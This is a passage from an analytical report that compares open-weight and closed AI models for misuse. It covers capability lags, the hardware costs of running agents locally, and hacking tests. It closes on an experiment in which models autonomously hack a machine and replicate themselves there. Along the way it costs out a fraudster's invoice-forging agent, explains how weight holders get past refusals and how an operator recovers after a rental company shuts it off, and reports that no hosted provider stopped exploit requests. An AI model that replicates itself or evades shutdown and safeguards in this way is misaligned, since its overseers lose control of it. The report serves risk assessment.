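| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 5 hours |

If open models lag closed ones by four months, a local agent would complete a harmful project that takes a skilled person ten hours more often than not. If the lag is seven months, the agent would usually fail. Both figures are within the range of published estimates, so the benchmarks do not establish whether such a project still needs a closed model.

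The calculation also assumes that the doubling time was constant over the whole lag and that a lag on a general index applies equally to long tasks. Mozilla's 4.4 months is the only estimate here that comes from task lengths alone. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's record on them may be weak evidence of how well it deceives a bookkeeper.

It also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. This supports the assumption for the table, where every horizon is longer than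 30 minutes. But METR acknowledged in January that its suite at the time had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, so there was little evidence about the longest tasks.

A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon and sometimes succeeds on longer ones, so Mozilla draws the limits too sharply when it writes that open and closed models can both do a task of under eight hours and that neither can do one of more than twelve. If a local agent had a one in four chance of completing a task, four independent attempts would give it a 68% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. An operator with their own hardware can still keep trying, provided that failed attempts do not expose them and that they can recognise a success.

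A human operator can also compensate for a weaker model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours. Both models are closed, and a pilot on one task cannot show much, but the result suggests that a person working with a model can make up for a four-month lag by spending nearly twice as long. A fraudster working alone could easily spare that time, but the lag would matter more to someone who wanted to leave hundreds of agents running unattended.

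### Whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

Some critics think that benchmarks exaggerate what any model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths projected from Epoch's index are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios are based on projections at a stricter success rate than METR's 27 hours, so dividing that figure by 33 would be wrong. But they suggest that the hours in the table are too high for messy work.

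Epoch's staff found a similar problem when they gave models 11 tasks from their jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

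The benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list eight that Epoch had recently reviewed. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

If benchmarks exaggerated every model's ability equally, the hours in the table would be too high, but the lag in months would be unaffected, because a closed model would still have reached each real level of ability the same number of months earlier. The lag is wrong if benchmarks exaggerate the ability of open-weight models more than that of closed ones, as the private tests suggest and Mowshowitz believes.

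Evidence from people who use open-weight models is more favourable to those models. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla helped to run, 17% named inadequate performance as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. Mozilla concludes that poor tooling, more than poor capability, keeps open-weight models out of finished products, though it is an advocate of open-source AI. Developers who give these models only routine work may never notice what the models can't do, but many frauds also consist of routine work.

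A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between skills. According to Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 took first place in a public contest for building web pages and beat the closed models on a test of web research. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work scored with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with that lead would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was much larger on a test of finding several facts in a very long document, where Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of the tests in its comparison of skills.

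The fraudster's agent mainly needs to search the web and write a plausible invoice, and open-weight models are at or near the frontier in both tasks. An open-weight agent that had to read a company's entire archive to find something worth stealing would be at more of a disadvantage.

### A steady lag when progress speeds up

When progress speeds up, the gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over its whole record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. With a four-month lag, closed models can do tasks 1.5 times as long as open-weight models can if time horizons double every 196.5 days, and 1.9 times as long if they double every 130.8 days. At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 2.2. METR used a different set of tasks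 in November, so some of the change may not be a real acceleration.

The same correction applies to Mozilla's report. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the tasks they can complete are therefore 1.74 times shorter. This ratio assumes that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. With METR's newer estimate of the doubling time, the ratio rises to 2.3.

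Closed developers may be speeding up because they use their own models for research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At double speed, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead used to. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now".

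A steady lag in months would also mean that open developers were speeding up, since otherwise the lag would grow. They too can use AI for research, including rented closed models. But they can't use models that competitors keep to themselves, so their lag could start to grow if the leading laboratories released less of their best work.

Even if the ratio between the closed and open frontiers stays constant, the difference in hours grows. With a four-month lag, the closed frontier is now 27 hours and the open one 12.5, a difference of 14.5 hours. After one more doubling they would be 54 and 25, a difference of 29 hours. A company that defends itself with the best closed model might therefore gain a larger advantage over local agents, at least in work where longer tasks matter.

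None of this makes local agents weaker. In the same example, the open-weight horizon reaches 27 hours only four months after the closed one, even if closed models have moved much further ahead by then. Providers therefore have a few months of control over a harm that only the newest closed models can carry out. Their control lasts somewhat longer over people who need a model small enough to run on one graphics card.

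## Hardware calculations for running a capable agent locally

The best open-weight models are far too large for one graphics card, so someone running an agent at home has to use a smaller model that is further behind the frontier. How much further depends mainly on memory. The weights have to fit in memory that the processor can read quickly, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the agent works. Simple arithmetic gives both limits closely enough to tell whether a model can run on a home computer or needs a data centre.

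### Memory

The weights take up

memory for weights (in bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually released models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 13.5 GB. Real files are a little larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and often keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5.

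Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, puts the loss from rounding to 4 bits at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model that fitted on a laptop in May 2026 scored 47 on that index. Developers can avoid most of this loss by training a model to work at 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Hobbyists also go below 4 bits. One fitted DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, into 80.8 GB by storing most of the model at about 2 bits.

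An agent also needs memory for its context, the text it is currently working with. The model keeps a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In the standard design it stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, so

cache = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens of context

A model with 64 layers and lists of 1,024 one-byte numbers needs about 131 KB of cache per token. The instructions for OpenClaw, the fraudster's harness, call for a context of 32,000 tokens, which would take 4.2 GB. Cache size varies widely between designs. Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for only 8,000 tokens, and at that rate 32,000 tokens would take 28 GB, twice as much as the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. Whether an agent fits on a consumer card can therefore depend more on the cache than on the weights.

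### Speed

To produce a token, the processor has to read every weight it uses for that token. For one user this gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

A dense model uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, less than 4%. The rest must still be in memory because the next token may use them. A mixture-of-experts model therefore runs faster than a dense model of the same size but needs as much memory.

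*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows how far real speeds fall below the ceiling, using measurements from an Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip, which reads memory at 546 GB per second.

| Model at 4 bits | Read per token | Ceiling | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 40 GB | 14 tokens per second | 8–12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | About 2.75 GB | About 200 tokens per second | 40–60 |

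The formula is fairly accurate for the dense model but not for gpt-oss-120b, which reached less than a third of its calculated maximum speed. This is probably because gpt-oss-120b has so few weights to read that other work, such as reading the cache and choosing experts, takes most of the time. The mixture-of-experts model still ran about five times as fast as a dense model with fewer parameters.

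### Three models at 4 bits

| | Qwen3.6 27B | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 117 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active per token | 27 billion | 5.1 billion | 104 billion |
| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 58.5 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Reported size | 15 GB | 63 GB | 1.56 TB |
| Hardware that holds it | One consumer card | A desktop with 96 GB | Twenty 80 GB accelerators |

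Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer. At exactly 4 bits, its weights would need eighteen accelerators (data-centre graphics processors) with 80 GB each, before counting any cache. Thunder Compute, which rents out such processors, gives the size as roughly 1.56 TB, which raises the number to twenty. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so an operator would have to link three servers. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 accelerators, at 288 GB each, could also hold the weights.

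K3's cache grows more slowly than the model's size suggests because 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token. If the accelerators take turns, each processing its own layers, K3 can generate tokens no faster than a single accelerator could read all the active weights. For an H100, a common 80 GB accelerator that reads 3,350 GB per second, that limit is about 58 tokens per second. Splitting each layer across several accelerators raises the limit but requires them to exchange data constantly.

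A model of about 120 billion parameters fits on an expensive desktop or laptop whose CPU and GPU share a large pool of memory. For example, gpt-oss-120b takes up 63 GB, which leaves 33 GB free on a 96 GB machine. That is plenty for an agent's context.

The 27-billion-parameter model fits on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top consumer card, which has 32 GB of memory. With 15 GB of weights, a 4.2 GB cache and about 2 GB for the software, an agent would use roughly 21 GB. The card reads 1,792 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 119 tokens per second.

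Qwen3.6 27B, the smallest of the three models, scores 46 on the Intelligence Index, while gpt-oss-120b scores 33. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Qwen3.6 27B came out eight months later, in April 2026, and needs a quarter as much memory. A rule that restricted only very large models or very large computers would soon miss capabilities it was meant to cover.

### What the hardware costs

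GPU prices have risen sharply during 2026. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. In August its lowest US price was $4,288, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). On November 15, the cheapest of 21 models at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports. A complete PC may cost less than the card alone. Windows Central found a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 for less than $4,799.99, the card's starting price at the time.

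The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage to enormous orders for AI data centres. It adds that NVIDIA is "purportedly" giving its limited memory to the products that earn the most per gigabyte, which puts consumer cards with a lot of memory at a disadvantage. Cheaper cards have also become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months.

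The shortage affects large-memory desktops even more. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs $22,299 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The 96 GB version costs $6,799, only $200 more than the cheapest RTX 5090. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB therefore costs $15,500, or $37 per extra gigabyte. That is about 3.9 times what Apple charged for the same upgrade in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Dent (2026), in *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive*, attributes much of the increase to memory and storage prices.

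Four of the 512 GB machines would have enough memory for Kimi K3 and would cost about $89,000 in total. If Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads memory twice as fast as the M5 Max, as earlier Ultra chips did compared with their Max counterparts, the four machines together could produce at most about 21 tokens per second. Accelerators are faster, but they have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, so twenty would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

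Electricity matters much less than the purchase price. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, or 13.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $2.35 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Twenty H100s, at 700 watts each, draw 14 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a dozen average American homes. A utility might notice that load in a flat, although a fast home charger for an electric car draws nearly as much.

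These hardware constraints would not deter the fraudster. If each false invoice takes 5,000 tokens to plan and write, and a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 generates 70 tokens per second (about 60% of its theoretical maximum), the agent could produce about 1,200 invoices a day. If the card lasts two years, the hardware and electricity cost roughly a cent per invoice. Higher memory prices may put off hobbyists, but they would matter little to a fraudster who collects on even one invoice a month. Many people already own a suitable machine.

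### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top consumer graphics card match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It calculated that the largest model that fits at 4 bits per parameter, with a context of 8,000 tokens, has about 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the 5090. Epoch then took the best open models below the limit, fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of frontier models, and calculated the average distance between the lines.

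| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

In Epoch's data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 55 six months earlier.

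The lag was longest on LM Arena, but small models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. The three shorter lags are not really separate evidence, because the Intelligence Index at the time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

Several features of the method probably make the lag look too short for an agent. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. It also assumed a context a quarter as long as OpenClaw requires. Finally, it assumed 4-bit copies when it calculated what would fit on a card, but preferred scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision hosted versions. This last problem is small, because the frontier in Epoch's data rose from 30 to 69 on the index in 15 months, or 2.6 points a month, so a loss of 1 to 3 points from quantization would add about a month to the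 lag at most.

On the other hand, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the card's own memory, which excludes large mixture-of-experts models. An operator can run these models by keeping some of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and accepting slower output. Epoch thinks such compromises would shorten the lag modestly.

Epoch AI's list of studies on open-weight models, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no update of this estimate. The closest is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which identifies, at roughly six-month intervals, the best model that could run on a 128 GB laptop at 5 tokens per second or faster. The top score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. But the article doesn't include closed models for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the lag has changed. Its scores also come from full-precision hosted versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which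 scored the 47, probably does worse on an actual laptop, where it runs heavily compressed.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who builds local systems, predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself behind the best closed models, so the forecast implies a total lag of more than 18 months, which is less optimistic than Epoch's finding. The forecast may be more relevant to agents than Epoch's estimate, since none of Epoch's four measures consists mainly of long tasks with tools, but it is one person's judgement.

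This disagreement matters because the earlier calculation from task lengths gives a time horizon of 8.5 hours for a six-month lag, 2.7 hours for a 12-month lag and less than one hour for an 18-month lag. Any of these would be long enough for an invoice. A person could split a longer project into pieces that fit within the time horizon, but would then have to supervise the project.

### What the estimates leave out

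The speed formula covers only the time spent generating output, but agents also process a lot of input. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each input token. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.7 quadrillion operations to process 32,000 tokens, which takes 17 seconds on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The cache avoids most of this work on later steps, as long as the harness only adds to the end of the text. Generation also slows as the context grows. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that speeds on recent Apple laptops fall by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens.

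The formula also assumes one agent. If several agents share a dense model, each read of the weights can serve all of them, so total output rises well above the ceiling for one user. Sharing helps less with a mixture-of-experts model, because different agents' tokens use different experts and the processor has to read more of the weights. Each agent also needs its own cache. With 15 GB of weights and 2 GB for software, a 32 GB card has room for three caches of 4.2 GB, so running hundreds of agents at once would take many cards or a data centre.

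Reliability over a long run is harder to estimate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98.5% per step, it succeeds only 22% of the time. A loss of accuracy too small to notice on a benchmark of short questions could therefore matter a lot in a long task. Real agents catch some of their errors, so the actual effect is smaller, but memory and bandwidth figures aren't enough to calculate how much smaller. Home machines also overheat, crash and restart for updates, and their owners have no one on call to fix them.

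### Four kinds of local machine

The critics' argument treats a local model as one thing, but people use the word for quite different machines.

| Where the model runs | Largest model at 4 bits | Hardware cost, late 2026 | Delay behind closed models | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer with a 32 GB card | About 40 billion parameters | $6,600 for the card | 6–12 months in 2025, perhaps longer for agents | Only the operator |
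| Workstation with 96–512 GB | About 150–800 billion | $6,800–$22,300 | Probably in between | Only the operator |
| Private server | The largest available | Up to several hundred thousand dollars | About 3–10 months, depending on the test | The operator, and the data centre if it houses the server |
| Rented machines | The largest available | An hourly fee | The same as a private server | The rental company |

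Even the largest workstation, with 512 GB of memory, cannot hold the best American open-weight model in memory. Raschka lists that model, Amazon Ergo, at 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each.

These calculations weaken the critics' argument, which tends to combine the best features of different rows of the table. An operator who wants a model a few months behind the frontier that nobody else can switch off must buy and house a server that few individuals can afford. Most people who need such a model will rent, so the rental company can switch the machine off, though it will usually need a complaint or a warrant first.

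An operator can recover from being shut off by a rental company. Moving Kimi K3 to another company's machines means copying 1.56 TB, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a 15 GB model takes two minutes. The new company must also have enough free accelerators and accept the operator as a customer, which may take longer than the copying. If rental companies shared information about customers they had banned, each shutdown would be harder to recover from.

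### Splitting a model across volunteers' machines

People who can't afford a server could pool their graphics cards. Each volunteer's machine holds a few layers of the model. A token's data passes through the machines in order, and the last one returns the result. Petals, an open-source system from 2022, works this way and has run a model with 176 billion parameters at about one token per second.

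Kimi K3 would run very slowly if it were split across graphics cards in separate homes. Its 93 layers average about 17 GB each, so a 32 GB card can hold only one, and each token would have to pass through 93 homes. If each hop over the internet takes 30 milliseconds, one token takes 2.8 seconds and a 5,000-token invoice takes nearly four hours. A 63 GB model needs only three or four cards. With three hops, it could generate up to 11 tokens per second, which is slow but usable.

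The volunteers' machines also have to stay online. If each of 93 machines is available 99% of the time and there are no spare copies, the whole chain works only 39% of the time (0.99⁹³). With two volunteers for each layer, it works 99% of the time if their failures are independent, but the network then needs 186 cards.

An agent that uses such a network depends on a peer-to-peer protocol again, even if its operator never sends a message to another agent. The volunteers need shared rules to find each other, announce which layers they hold and replace a machine that drops out. These rules connect parts of a model, so they are not strictly an agent protocol, but their design raises the same question of who can refuse whom. A network could require users to identify themselves, and volunteers could share a list of identities to reject. Without some form of identification, volunteers could not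 reliably tell the fraudster's requests from the accountant's.

Refusal would have to be fairly widespread to work. If one volunteer turns the fraudster away, the request goes to someone else with the same layer. If everyone with that layer refuses, the fraudster can download it and run it at home, since a single layer fits on one card. Volunteers would therefore have to withhold more layers than the fraudster can host. A network with common rules could realistically do this, but scattered individuals could not. The protocol's design would therefore matter a good deal to anyone who needed a model of K3's size, but not to a fraudster who can do the job with a 27-billion-parameter model.

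## Controlled tests of open-weight models in hacking and self-copying

Breaking into a company's network takes much more skill than writing a false invoice, so hacking tests give a better idea of whether an open-weight model can do serious damage without much help from a person. In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on two kinds of test.

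One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what it does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by who could usually solve them: 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months before its release. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

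The other test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

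From both tests, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long project going. An operator could partly fix trouble with long projects by supervising the agent or improving the harness, but couldn't fix a lack of skill that way.

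The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted models, so they don't show what an operator with a private server would pay. At the advertised prices, an attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if they all failed at the same step.

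### Newer open-weight models

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking for about a month, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

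K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The best closed models had managed six or seven out of ten. If each run had an independent one in ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation makes this look easier than it is, because a failed run has no consequences there but might alert somebody on a real network.

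The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is given each flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, with partial credit for incomplete exploits. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like, on any of the flaws. The top closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3's score came entirely from partial credit, so it probably overstates how useful the model would be to an attacker.

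The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker without special access, the closed models' advantage is therefore smaller than the tests measured, and on some tasks the open-weight model may be the better tool. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar weakness in the earlier model, which refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without giving a reason. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not observe or block what the model did.

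In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was better at finishing exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model and concludes that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

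Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and has argued for limiting access to such models. However, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

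Scores are hard to compare across tests. In the joint assessment, the top closed models reached the most serious outcome on about half of ExploitBench's flaws, but Anthropic counted complete exploits in only 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts. The two tests covered different closed models and may have counted success differently, so comparisons between models in the same test are more reliable.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability combines several benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October and found that it scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That gap is longer than the roughly four months between Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3's release. Part of the difference may come from when the count starts, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly six to seven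 months before Epoch published its estimate.

The most recent test addresses a doubt about the general benchmarks, whose private versions predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. One represents a small company that follows basic security guidance, and every machine on it runs real-time antivirus software (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). K3.1 Pro got through this network in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), which is too few runs to show that K3.1 Pro was better. Neither model completed the hardest network.

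K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released five months before its own weights came out, even though its developer, Moonshot, had tried to make it worse at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The attempt may have made K3.1 Pro weaker than it would otherwise have been. But a developer can do this only before release, and people with the weights may be able to train the ability back in.

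| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or date it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 narrow tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 narrow tasks (July) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones (July) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking benchmarks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined hacking index (October) | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
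| AISI, three better-defended networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI judged in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July while open-weight models had become more capable. The table supports this. The estimates stay between four and seven months, but the level they refer to rose from that of Opus 4.5 in the July network test to that of Mythos 5 in December.

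### From a published fix to a working attack

Epoch AI used the Firefox browser to test whether an open-weight model can attack software that people actually use, which tests on simulated networks don't show. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users. An attacker who can identify the flaw from the corrected code has a short time to exploit it against users who don't have the update yet.

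Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from the security fixes in all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each time, working offline and with only the information available on the release date, the model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest exploit took 12 hours. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing.

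That price excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. The six attacks, at $1,000 each, were about 6% of that. A first-time attacker would have to pay some of the other costs, though perhaps not all, because researchers try many things that an attacker would skip. Anyone repeating the attack on the next version would pay only the $1,000.

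The result may also depend partly on the target being Firefox. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about another $100,000. Against the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw in the published fix with a second, unpatched one. Epoch reported the second flaw, and Mozilla patched it on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect this to make such attacks harder, but the failure on Chrome doesn't reassure them much, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

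Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* offers a rough comparison with a closed model, Mythos Preview, which built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch's six out of six is a higher rate, but its test was easier to pass. Anthropic counted individual fixes and required the exploit to run an attacker's code. Epoch counted whole releases, where the model could pick whichever fix was most useful, and required only that the page read a file.

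Epoch ran GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's, rather than on its own hardware, and no provider refused a request or triggered a safeguard. The testers described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise their requests looked like those of a real attacker. Given this result, the 0.9 chance of a provider stopping an agent in the earlier example looks too high. One customer's experience is a small sample, and a host might act on a complaint from a victim. Still, many of the agents that a provider could stop in principle may run without interruption. If so, an attacker gains less freedom by moving from a hosted open-weight model to a local one than the critics' argument assumes.

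### An experiment in self-copying

A local agent is already hard to stop on one machine, and it would be harder to stop if it could put working copies of itself on other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research that tested whether current models can do this.

In each run, an agent received a single instruction to break into a particular machine and set up a copy of a model and its harness there, then worked without help. The target ran a website that the researchers had built with a single flaw. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests on the target machine. The main comparison used the same target for every model.

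| Model | Released by | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba, open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba, open-weight | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Alibaba, open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
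| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic, closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI, closed | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |

Whether to count refusals depends on who controls the model. An operator who holds the weights can get past refusals, so the higher figure better reflects the risk from a local model. With a closed model, repeated refusals may also draw the provider's attention.

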